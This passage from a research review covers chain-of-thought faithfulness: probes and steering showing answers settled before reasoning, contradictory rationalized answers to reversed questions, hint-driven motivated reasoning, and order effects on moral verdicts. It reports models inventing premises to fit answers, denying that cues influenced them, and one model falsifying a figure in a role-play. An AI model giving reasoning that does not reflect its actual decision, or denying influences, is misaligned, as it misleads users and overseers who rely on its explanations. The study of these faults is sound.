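That explanation fits the comparison between tasks better than the comparison between models. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning and had the best probe score, 0.88, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the worst, 0.69. When the researchers replaced Gemma 2 2B's reasoning with an ellipsis on questions it had answered correctly, only 2% of those answers changed. So its answers hardly depended on the reasoning, even though the probe couldn't predict them well. A low score may mean only that the answer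 isn't encoded along a single direction at that token.

Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when the researchers inserted reasoning with a small mistake that implied the opposite answer, the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers on the anachronism questions, where the probe had been almost perfect. So even when an answer is predictable in advance, text that contradicts it can still change it. In ordinary use, the model writes the reasoning itself and may seldom contradict its early answer.

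### Pushing the answer the other way

A probe can predict an answer without detecting anything that causes it. To test for a causal role, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of $w$ to the activations while the model was generating its reply, a technique called steering. On questions the model had answered correctly, they steered it toward the wrong answer. As a control, they steered it equally strongly in a random direction at right angles to $w$.

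Steering along $w$ often flipped the answer, and did so more often than the random push in every combination of model and task. The flip rate from the random push leveled off at around half, about what guessing would produce on a yes/no question. The gap was widest in the largest models, mainly because random pushes affected them less.

The flipped answers came with two kinds of bad reasoning. Sometimes the model invented a premise. For example, a model steered toward calling a sports statement plausible wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which implied its new answer. Other times, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. One model correctly restated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

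General confusion doesn't easily explain why a model would invent a premise that fits its new conclusion. But many replies were also confused. GPT-5-mini, which classified the replies, found both faults in 108 of a random sample of 200, more than had either fault alone. Replies with both faults became more common as the push got stronger.

Another possible explanation for the Messi reply is that steering changed how the model represented Messi, and the model then reasoned properly from a corrupted fact. In that case the written reasoning would still be producing the answer. The replies about limes seem to rule this out, because the answer changed without any support in the text. However, the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so the steering may have acted directly on the words "yes" and "no". They acknowledge this and leave to future work the test that would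 settle it, which is to stop steering before the final answer. The experiment shows that a direction found before the reasoning can change the answer, but not how much that direction determines the answer without steering.

### Contradictory answers, each with good reasons

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found signs of the same problem without using a model's activations. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and filtered them so that giving the same answer to both would be a contradiction. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step before each answer.

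When asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly said no in 198 of 200 runs. With the places swapped, the same comparison gives yes, but the model said no in 126 of 200 runs, often arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument looks reasonable to someone who sees only one reply.

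A pair qualified only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 points, the model leaned toward yes or no on that whole type of question, and the lean favored the wrong answer on the version it did worse on. These criteria excluded isolated contradictions. Here are some of the results, for models released in 2024 and the first half of 2025.

| Model | Share of pairs that qualified |
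|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest figure represents two pairs. A manual check suggested that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering, so ambiguity could explain the lowest rates in the table but not the highest. Thinking also reduced contradictions partly because the model sometimes declined to answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no clear answer at least once on 27.1% of questions. With 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and the rate of contradictory pairs rose to 0.25%. On some questions it had declined under the lower limit, the model made up reasons for a yes or a no when it reasoned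 for longer.

Arcuschin and colleagues interpret these contradictions as rationalization of a lean toward yes or no, but they also consider that rewording a question may change which facts the model recalls, so that it reasons honestly from different facts. One of their cases could be read either way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on, answered that the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran* in 25 of 25 runs. When they reversed the question, it answered that *Puratchikkaaran* came out later in 23 of 25. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999 and changed the date of *Puratchikkaaran* to fit its answer. When asked directly, it could not give that film's release date.

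Recall can't explain every case. In the typical model, 18% of the qualifying pairs involved the same facts and a different argument, as with the river and the salt flat. The lean toward an answer also exists before the reasoning. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe on activations from before the reasoning accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how far the model leaned toward yes on different types of question, including types the probe hadn't seen in training. The researchers didn't steer the model along this lean, so they haven't tested whether it causes the contradictions.

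Forced choice isn't the main cause either. When the prompt allowed "N/A", the rate fell from 7.42% to 4.76% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only from 13.49% to 12.81% for GPT-4o-mini.

### Reasoning that follows a prior lean

Reversed pairs can expose a lean only on questions that have an opposite. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured it on ordinary multiple-choice questions by using the answer-first format as an instrument. They took the probability $p_i$ that a model gave to each of $n$ options without reasoning, and treated these probabilities as its initial belief. The strength of the belief comes from their normalized entropy:

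$$-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\log p_i$$

This is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when the options are equally likely, so a low value means a strong belief.

The main analysis tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on commonsense questions. When its initial belief was strong, it wrote shorter reasoning, with more words supporting one option and fewer rejecting the others. It also kept its original answer more often, including when that answer was wrong. Wan and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support what they already believe.

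Some of this behavior is sensible. Easy questions need less discussion, and a confident answer is usually worth keeping if confidence goes with accuracy. The evidence is also correlational, since the researchers didn't change the model's beliefs to see whether its reasoning changed with them. The better evidence for a bias comes from questions where the model was confidently wrong and its reasoning failed to correct the answer.

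Their account predicts that reasoning should help more with algebra than with common sense, because a model seldom has a strong belief about the answer to a calculation it hasn't done. Mistral-7B's results fit this prediction, since its score rose from 21.7% to 34.3% on algebra problems and fell from 71.1% to 69.0% on common sense. OLMo2-7B's results fit less neatly, since it gained 28 points on algebra but also 14 on common sense.

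In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint meant to bias them toward one option. The hint was an expert's opinion, a hidden tag marking the correct choice, or an earlier reply, attributed to the model, that stated the answer. If the hint made a model switch to the suggested option, they labeled its reasoning as motivated.

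The earlier reply attributed to the model was the most effective hint. It recreates the answer-first format, because the model has to explain an answer it appears to have already given. The hint worked even though the prompt asked for reasoning before the final answer, so putting the reasoning first offers little protection in a conversation where the model has already taken a position.

They then trained probes on activations from before the reasoning, using only replies that never mentioned the hint. These probes predicted which replies would be motivated with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. An easier task was to distinguish answers that had switched to the hint from answers that would have matched it anyway. On this task, these probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model that was given the complete reasoning. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

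The probe that predicts a switch may be detecting uncertainty rather than a decision, because a model that is unsure of its answer is more likely to follow a hint. In one test on Qwen3-8B, another probe identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning, close to chance accuracy in the middle, and 95% accuracy near the end. The model could have produced this pattern by settling on the hinted option at the start, or by returning to the hint when it was time to answer.

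### The point where the answer stops changing

A model can also start a long chain of thought undecided and settle on an answer partway through. In 2023, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* proposed testing for this by stopping the reasoning at different points and asking for an answer immediately. If the answer no longer changes as more reasoning is included, the remaining text probably isn't producing it.

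Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence for three open reasoning models on mathematics, logic and science questions. They excluded questions that a model answered correctly without reasoning, so the results cover those where reasoning improved the output. In most chains of reasoning, confidence in the final answer jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

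The models' answers stopped changing after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Google's Gemma 4 26B, depending on the dataset, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. The models still often expressed doubts and rechecked their work after that point.

Some chains showed real revision before the boundary. The model confidently gave one answer when stopped early and a different one when stopped later. In these chains, the answer was still open when the reasoning began, and the reasoning changed it. In gpt-oss-20b's mathematics runs, chains with such intermediate guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer.

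The researchers also altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. Altering 20% of the numbers before the boundary left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the altered numbers came after it. With 50% altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the model still had its intact early reasoning when the altered numbers came late, but when they came early, the researchers had removed everything after the boundary. Altering half of the later numbers still changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the later text has some effect.

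Stopping a model midway and demanding an answer itself changes the format. Scalena and colleagues note that this may push the model to commit to an answer it would otherwise have kept considering. They add that the text after the boundary may still be useful, for example in supporting later turns of a conversation.

How early the answer is settled also depends on how difficult the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On questions that mainly required recalling a fact, a probe could read the final answer long before a monitor could tell it from the text. On graduate-level science questions that took several steps, they found genuine reasoning. Ending the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

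They also found that backtracking occurred almost exclusively in replies where the probe recorded a large shift in the model's leaning. This is compatible with the rechecking without effect that Scalena and colleagues describe, because a reply can contain one real change of answer followed by rechecks that leave the new answer unchanged.

### An early answer that reasoning doesn't fix

Settling on an answer early does the most damage when that answer is wrong. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Qwen3-8B that the user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 100 meters away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the correct answer is to drive. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. With its thinking mode on and 4,096 tokens available, it still chose walking in 85% to 100% of sampled runs, depending on the system prompt. In one run, the model wrote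 "if the car is already parked near the car wash, maybe" in its reasoning but did not pursue the point.

In an initial experiment, a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 31 replies before they reached an answer. Thinking appeared to reduce the error in that experiment, but the improvement vanished when Jo raised the limit.

A consistent mistake doesn't prove that the answer was settled before the reasoning began. The model may have misread the problem as one about distance and then reasoned its way to "walk" each time. Jo looked for more direct evidence with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle detected "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 17% of readings on unrelated prompts. It also detected "walk" in five of the six runs that ended in "drive", which suggests that longer reasoning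 occasionally overturned an initial tendency toward "walk". The samples are small, and Jo calls the result preliminary.

The oracle's accuracy also depended on how the question was worded. In a check on 16 runs where the model had already begun to state its recommendation, the oracle answered correctly in 2 runs when asked what answer the model was going to give, and in 11 when asked whether the model was going to say walk or drive.

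### What reasoning first can guarantee

Settling an easy question before writing the reasoning, such as whether an iPhone is out of place in 1945, is often harmless. It can even help if the model keeps a correct answer despite a mistake in its written reasoning. But the explanation may still mislead someone who wants to know how the model decided, because a sound argument for an answer may not be what produced it.

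Some evidence also suggests that reasoning models depend more on what they write. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on gpt-oss-20b. The probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering flipped hardly any more answers than a random push did. They suggest that training makes such models rely more on the written reasoning. They tested only one model and one steering method, so the method itself may have failed. But the late commitment boundary in the same model also suggests that it relies on its written reasoning.

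Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, provide stronger evidence that the reasoning matters. They stopped Qwen3-14B's reasoning at various points on 500 difficult multiple-choice questions and took its answer. Accuracy was 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% with up to 512 tokens, 70.8% with up to 2,048 and 76.6% with up to 8,192. When they replaced the reasoning with text of equal length from a different question, accuracy fell by about 18 points for both Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b, so the content of the reasoning helped, not just the extra tokens. Still, Qwen3-14B answered about half of the questions correctly without writing any reasoning.

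Training that rewards correct answers, like DeepSeek-R1's, doesn't ensure that a model depends on its reasoning. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, propose measuring the dependence directly. If $p$ is the probability of the model's answer after its reasoning, and $p_0$ is the probability of the same answer when the prompt forbids reasoning, their necessity score is

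$$\frac{\log p-\log p_0}{-(\log p+\log p_0)}$$

A score near 0 means the model would have given the answer anyway, and a score near 1 means the answer depended on the reasoning. The score can be misleading when both probabilities are high. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 gives 0.83, even though the model already strongly favored the answer without reasoning. The score therefore works better for comparing versions of a model, as Liu and colleagues do, than as an absolute measure.

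Asking for the reasoning first ensures that the model can draw on it when answering, but the model may have settled on an answer before it started writing. It might also have given the same reasons had it leaned the other way. A single reply can't rule out either possibility, however careful it looks. Someone without access to the model's activations can still ask the reversed question in a new session. If the two replies are well argued but contradict each other, at least one of the arguments can't be trusted.

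## Moral verdicts given before and after an explanation

Moral questions have no answer key, so researchers can't count errors to determine whether the verdict should come before or after the explanation. They can still measure how often the verdict changes between the two formats, in which direction, and whether the reasons change too.

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) put 1,367 moral scenarios to 28 models. It asked each question in six forms, combining three wordings with two orders of the possible actions, and averaged each model's choices over all six. Some models seemed unsure about clear-cut cases because their answers changed with the wording. The six forms did not test whether it matters when a model gives its reasons.

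### Everyday disputes from Reddit

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this using 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault, or that more information was needed. In one post, a man's girlfriend asked him to make her Earl Grey, though caffeine gives her severe anxiety. He asked if she was sure, and she felt judged. Three of the four models gave the verdict that no one was at fault.

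Both prompts asked for one of the five labels and a paragraph explaining it, but in opposite orders. The researchers compared them on 1,200 texts (100 original posts and 1,100 edited ones). They used GPT-4.1's first answers to choose equal numbers of texts for each of the four verdicts other than "more information". The results for the 100 original posts are the easiest to interpret, because only the format changed.

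| Model | Verdicts that changed with the order | Rough 95% interval | Posts with any disagreement in three identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 13–29% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 6–20% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 18–36% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 21–39% | 9.8% |
| All four | 22.8% | 19–27% | 8.3% |

The intervals, which the paper doesn't give, come from the usual approximation for a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ items:

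$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The intervals are wide, with only 100 posts per model. The interval for all four models should be wider still, because the models judged the same posts. Qwen's rate exceeds Claude's by 17 points, with an interval of about 6 to 28, so that difference is fairly secure. DeepSeek's rate exceeds Claude's by 14 points, with an interval of 3 to 25. That difference is less secure, and part of it may reflect DeepSeek's greater variation between identical runs. The other differences could easily be due to chance.

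The last column is only a rough noise floor for these flip rates, because it counts a post if any of three runs disagreed, while a flip rate compares two replies. If one run disagrees with the other two, two of the three possible pairs differ, so two runs would differ on about two thirds as many posts, or 5.5% overall.

But the column also covers all 2,939 posts, and more than half of the verdicts on those blamed the other person, the most stable verdict. Only a quarter of the 100 test posts were of that kind. Editing a post's text changed 8.9% of verdicts that blamed the other person and 54.0% of verdicts that blamed no one. The average rate of change over the four verdicts is about 36%, nearly three times the 12.4% reported for the full set. If disagreement between identical runs rises in the same proportion, the noise floor for the test posts would be about 16% overall, with 8% for GPT-4.1,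 12% for Claude, 19% for Qwen and 26% for DeepSeek.

That estimate is probably too high, because the rates for the separate verdicts imply an overall figure above 12.4%, but the overall flip rate of 22.8% still exceeds it. GPT-4.1's flip rate is well above its own floor and Qwen's is slightly above its floor, while Claude's and DeepSeek's changes could be mostly ordinary variation. Rerunning the answer-first prompt on the same 100 posts would show how much of the change is ordinary variation.

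It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from reasoning. In another format, the researchers moved the instructions into the system message, a block of text that developers use to set a model's task, and slightly shortened the definitions of the labels. The verdict still came first, so the model had no extra chance to reason. This format changed 22.5% of verdicts overall, almost exactly as many as reversing the order did, and 39% of GPT-4.1's. Some of the order effect may therefore occur because models are generally sensitive to how the prompt is laid out.

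### Agreement beyond chance

A flip rate depends partly on how often a model gives each verdict. A model that nearly always blames the other person will agree with itself most of the time, even if it ignores the details of the posts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated but each set kept its overall verdict frequencies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

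In Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's quality check, two reviewers judged whether each of 100 edits had changed the intended feature of a post. One said yes every time and the other said yes 98 times. They agreed on 98% of the edits, but kappa was 0, because a reviewer who always says yes would match the other that often without reading anything. This is also a weakness of kappa, since nearly all the edits may have worked, and careful reviewers could then get the same score.

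Across the 1,200 texts, verdicts from the formats that used fixed labels agreed 67.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.55. These two numbers imply that 28% agreement would be expected by chance, so the observed agreement was a little over halfway from chance to perfect.

### Which way the verdicts moved

When the explanation came first, the models were slightly more likely to answer "everyone" or "no one" when assigning blame. Together, these verdicts rose from 15.2% to 20.5%, while verdicts that blamed only one side fell from 71.0% to 67.2%. These shifts are small compared with a flip rate above 20%, so many of the individual changes must have canceled each other out.

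Removing the instructions had a much larger effect. The model then saw only the post and could reply in any form. The share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. On the original posts, 21.0% of the replies gave no verdict. Many of the free-form replies offered sympathy and practical advice.

The model that sorted these replies into verdicts overestimated how often they avoided judgment. It labeled 40% of a checked sample "no verdict", while human raters gave that label to 15% to 19%. It agreed with the raters much more closely on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all (kappa 0.79 to 0.90). By that measure, 775 verdicts changed from blaming the narrator, alone or with others, to clearing the narrator, and 100 changed the other way. The drop in blame is therefore real, though its exact size is uncertain.

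The free format also removed the list of verdicts and the instruction to act as a judge, so the difference can't be attributed to order. A test with fixed labels would make the model look much harsher than it is when someone pastes a family argument into a chatbot.

### When the model reasons first anyway

If answering too early caused most of the flips, reasoning models should be much more stable, since they reason before answering under either prompt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models on the same 1,200 texts and found an overall flip rate of 19.4%.

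The best comparisons are between closely related models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three fixed-label formats on 67.8% of texts without extended thinking and 69.2% with it. DeepSeek V3 did so on 58.6% of texts, and DeepSeek R1, its reasoning version, on 61.3%. Both differences could be chance, since with about 1,100 texts each, chance could produce gaps of up to roughly four points. OpenAI's o3-mini was far more consistent than GPT-4.1, at 78.4% against 58.9%, but the two models differ in more than their reasoning.

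Verdicts were less consistent when the reasoning visibly rechecked itself. They agreed in 37.9% of cases where it did so in all three formats, compared with 76.2% of cases where it never did. Difficult cases probably cause both the rechecking and the disagreement.

Newer models changed their verdicts less in a different test. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios with thinking switched off and on. The prompt asked for the verdict before the reasons, so switching thinking off produced an answer-first format. (Gemini 3 Flash could only be turned down to minimal thinking.) Madur asked each question three times per setting, and the majority verdicts differed between settings on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5.

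Claude averaged only 33 reasoning tokens per call, so "thinking" barely changed what it did. Short reasoning can't fully explain why verdicts rarely changed, because Gemini averaged 532 tokens and changed its verdicts just as rarely.

This test was also less likely to produce flips than the Reddit posts, because the verdict had two possible values instead of five, taking a majority removed some random variation, and many scenarios were textbook dilemmas with familiar answers. Without thinking, all five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios. On the other 21, thinking raised the average number of model pairs that agreed from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, though Madur notes that this increase would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. On four of the 79, thinking led one model to disagree with the others.

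For every model, thinking changed the stated reason for a verdict more often than the verdict itself. When Madur asked the models to name the ethical theory behind each judgment, thinking changed the theory they named in 9% to 19% of scenarios.

### Reasons before and after a trolley choice

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, examined the reasons in more detail. They wrote 640 versions of a trolley problem, a dilemma in which someone must choose who dies. In each version, a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can save only one of two people or groups. The choice might be between a boy and an elderly man, or between one doctor and five criminals. They mainly compared models that reasoned step by step before choosing with models that chose first and then gave their reasoning.

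After reading about 100 replies, the researchers drew up a list of 16 reasons. They classed half as consequentialist, or based on an act's results, and half as deontological, or based on duties, rights or fairness.

| Consequentialist reasons | Deontological reasons |
|---|---|
| Save the greater number | Treat everyone as morally equal |
| Save whoever will live longer | Save the vulnerable |
| Save whoever will contribute more to society | Save the underprivileged |
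| Save whoever has already contributed more | Choose at random |
| Save whoever has more dependents | Follow the law |
| Save the strong, who are likelier to survive | Favor the innocent over wrongdoers |
| Save the weak, so that everyone may survive | Give weight to animals' well-being |
| Save whoever would inspire others | Favor humans over animals |

Another model sorted the replies using this list. The researchers subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones, giving a score between −1 and 1. The score averaged 0.230 when the reasons came after the choice and 0.052 when they came before. If every reason belonged to one of the two classes, about 62% would be consequentialist after a choice and 53% before one. According to the paper's abstract, reasoning before the choice favors deontological principles. The average shifts in that direction, but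 consequentialist reasons remain slightly more common.

Reasoning first led models to save the larger group more often, even though they gave fewer consequentialist reasons. On a scale where 1 means a model always saved the larger group and 0 means it never did, the average was 0.641 when models chose first and 0.792 when they reasoned first.

The classification explains some of this. "Treat everyone as morally equal" counts as deontological, but if every life has equal value, it follows that five people should be saved instead of one. Models that used this reason more often also tended to save the larger group more often. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model choosing immediately relies more on associations with words like "doctor" and "criminal", then justifies its choice by social benefit. Their data fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

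They also found that, across models, reasons given before a choice correlated more strongly with how often the model saved the larger group than reasons given afterward. They interpret this as evidence that earlier reasons are more faithful to the decision. But the correlation is across whole models, so it doesn't show that the reasons in any particular reply produced its choice.

The comparison is also flawed because the two prompts labeled the reasoning section differently. The reasoning-first prompt called it "Scratchpad", but when the researchers used that label and asked for the decision first, the models still overwhelmingly wrote the scratchpad first. The decision-first prompt therefore used "Reasoning", which may have encouraged a different kind of writing, regardless of order. The models also had to choose "A" or "B", and a habit of picking one letter would pull the score for saving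 the larger group toward 0.5. For that alone to explain the drop from 0.792 to 0.641, the models would have to choose about half of their answers by letter.

### Does reasoning make models more utilitarian?

Utilitarianism says to maximize overall well-being. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before replying. They tested both models on two dilemmas. In the standard trolley case, pulling a lever diverts a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a bridge into the trolley's path.

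In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the study with four OpenAI models and varied the prompt's wording. The original prompt was "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" with an instruction to answer only yes or no and give the number of deaths. One variant described the situation instead of naming it. Another kept the name but asked whether the act was "morally permissible". The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers in 100 runs.

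| Model | Lever: original | Lever: described | Lever: permissible | Push: original | Push: described | Push: permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

With the original wording, GPT-4o looked far less utilitarian about the lever than the reasoning models, mainly because it refused or gave no clear answer in 69% of runs. It seldom answered no. The refusals and unclear answers apparently arose because the question asked for advice about killing someone. With either of the other wordings, GPT-4o almost always approved of pulling the lever. GPT-4o-mini, which is also not a reasoning model, approved with all three wordings. But it also answered "yes" when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of yes and no, so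 its answers may have little to do with the trolley problem.

The footbridge result held up better. When the prompt described the case, both reasoning models often approved of pushing, while the other two models never did. With the original wording, the reasoning models refused most of the time, which hid this difference. Still, this is limited evidence for an effect of reasoning because it comes from comparing different models from a single company. When Madur switched thinking on and off within the same model, the share of judgments labeled utilitarian changed by no more than five percentage points. Samway and colleagues found that reasoning models saved the larger group more often than similar conventional models, but those pairs also differed in their training.

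Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o answered yes to the original lever question in 30.3% of runs on March 5 but 14% on March 14, with the same prompt and model version. A researcher who tested one format on each date could have mistaken that drop for an effect of format.

### Is the reasoned verdict the truer one?

It is tempting to treat the verdict a model reaches after reasoning as its real judgment, or at least its better one. The argument for this needs several premises:

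1. A good moral verdict depends on the relevant facts and ignores irrelevant ones.
2. A model that reasons first can take more of the relevant facts into account.
3. Its verdict then depends on the reasoning it has written.
4. That reasoning follows what is morally relevant better than an immediate answer does.

If all of these hold, the reasoned verdict is more likely to be right when the two differ. Most people would agree that the relevant facts should decide a case, but they disagree about which facts are relevant. In the footbridge case, a consequentialist counts the people saved, while a deontologist may think that using someone's body to stop a trolley matters more.

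Reasoning plausibly lets a model consider more. The Reddit posts run to at least 1,000 characters and often contain several grievances, and a model has to examine both people's conduct to find that both were at fault. The increase in shared blame when the explanation came first is consistent with this, but it could also occur because a model that has just written a balanced paragraph picks a balanced label to match.

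A model's verdict on a short moral question may not depend on its written reasoning. Cox and colleagues' probe predicted small models' verdicts on social acceptability almost perfectly before the reasoning began. In the Reddit study, a model classified 58.3% of the reasoning traces as taking a side within the first third of the analysis, before considering both people in a balanced way.

The evidence is also mixed on whether reasoning follows what is morally relevant. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, added short cues to questions about which group of people to save. Some applied social pressure, such as a user saying which group they would prefer to save. Reasoning reduced the effect of these cues by an average of 65%. But it more than tripled the effect of another cue, equally irrelevant to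 who ought to be saved, which showed three examples of someone choosing the smaller group. The models' reasoning often treated these examples as clues to a hidden rule of the task.

Models didn't reliably report that a cue had affected their choices. In 78% of cases where a cue had a significant effect in the opposite direction from the one intended, the model correctly identified the cue when asked but denied that it had affected the choice. Cues moved choices by 12 to 18 points on average across three benchmarks, while identical reruns differed by only 1.1 to 2.5 points, so noise alone doesn't explain the shifts.

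The main objection to the argument is that reasoning can lead a model to abandon a sound first response. Written reasoning may give more weight to considerations that are easy to put into words, such as a head count or a written rule, than to those that are harder to state but may matter just as much, such as what is wrong with pushing a stranger off a bridge.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, found evidence for both sides. In one scenario, a hospital employee will lose a bonus, and perhaps her job, unless she falsifies the emergency room's average waiting time. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, consistently judged that she should report the true figure. But when it played the employee and had to reply with a single letter, it falsified the figure in 20 of 32 runs. Across many such scenarios, reasoning about the stakes first moved its choices back toward its own judgment,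 while equally long unrelated text did not have the same effect. This supports the reasoned verdict, but the support is weaker because the model had also reasoned before giving the judgment used as the standard.

In other scenarios, an employee who followed a written approval rule would harm someone who wasn't present. Reasoning moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B away from protecting that person and toward following the rule. Anyone who thinks preventing the harm matters more should prefer the immediate answer in these cases.

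Immediate answers aren't necessarily sound either, since they can reflect prejudice as well as insight. When Madur changed details such as a person's nationality or gender, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on three of ten sets of scenarios without thinking and on one of ten with thinking.

The case for preferring the verdict given after an explanation is strongest when the dispute depends on something the model can work out, such as who knew what or how many people would be hurt. It is much weaker when the facts are settled and the question is how to weigh them. It also doesn't help us choose between verdicts that differ because the instructions moved to the system message, since neither version gives the model more time to reason. In the Reddit study, moving the instructions changed verdicts as often as reversing the order of verdict and explanation did, so a change between the two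 orders is weak evidence that reasoning caused it.

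## What survey research found about question form in people

Survey researchers dealt with questions that have no answer key long before people gave moral dilemmas to language models. Their main tool is the split-ballot experiment, in which they randomly divide a sample of people in half, give each half a different version of a question, and compare the replies. Kalton and Schuman (1982) reviewed these experiments in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* and pointed out that, for opinions, they can show that two versions get different replies but usually can't show which version is better. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva faced the same limit with their Reddit posts.

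Question form can greatly affect answers even when people are reporting a fact. In one experiment on family income, interviewers asked some people whether they earned more than \$5,000, then more than \$7,500, and so on until they said no. With others, the interviewers started at \$25,000 and worked down until the person said yes. Only 37.5% of the first group reported an income of \$15,000 or more, compared with 63.7% of the second. Some people may have given whichever answer ended the questions sooner.

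### "Don't know" and other missing options

Interviewers have traditionally accepted "don't know" when someone volunteers it, but not offered it as an option. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people about two proposed laws that almost nobody could have heard of. Without that option, 30% gave an opinion. When the question offered "no opinion" as a reply, 10% or fewer gave an opinion.

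People also give opinions on laws that don't exist. In 1947 the market researcher Sam Gill offered people four views of a fictional Metallic Metals Act, and 70% claimed to have an opinion. George Bishop, of the University of Cincinnati, later asked about repealing an invented "1975 Public Affairs Act". According to the textbook page *Other problems with polls*, about a third of people took a side, and up to 10% still did when they could say they had no opinion. Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that when the polling company YouGov repeated the question in Britain, 18% had an opinion, split evenly between repealing the act and keeping it.

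*Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that people's answers about nonexistent policies aren't random, though an even split can look like guesswork. In this British study, people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to evaluate a nonexistent policy, while people who knew more about politics were less likely to. Sturgis and Smith concluded that people work out what the question probably means and answer that, guided by party loyalty and current debates. So an opinion on an imaginary law can express a real attitude toward something else. A model forced to choose when it lacks some of the facts may be doing something similar.

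Researchers can also ask "Do you have an opinion on this?" before the main question. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, this typically raised the share of people without an opinion by 20 to 25 percentage points. Among those who gave an opinion, the balance between the two sides usually stayed about the same. But the links between one opinion and another sometimes changed, growing stronger in one case and weaker in another.

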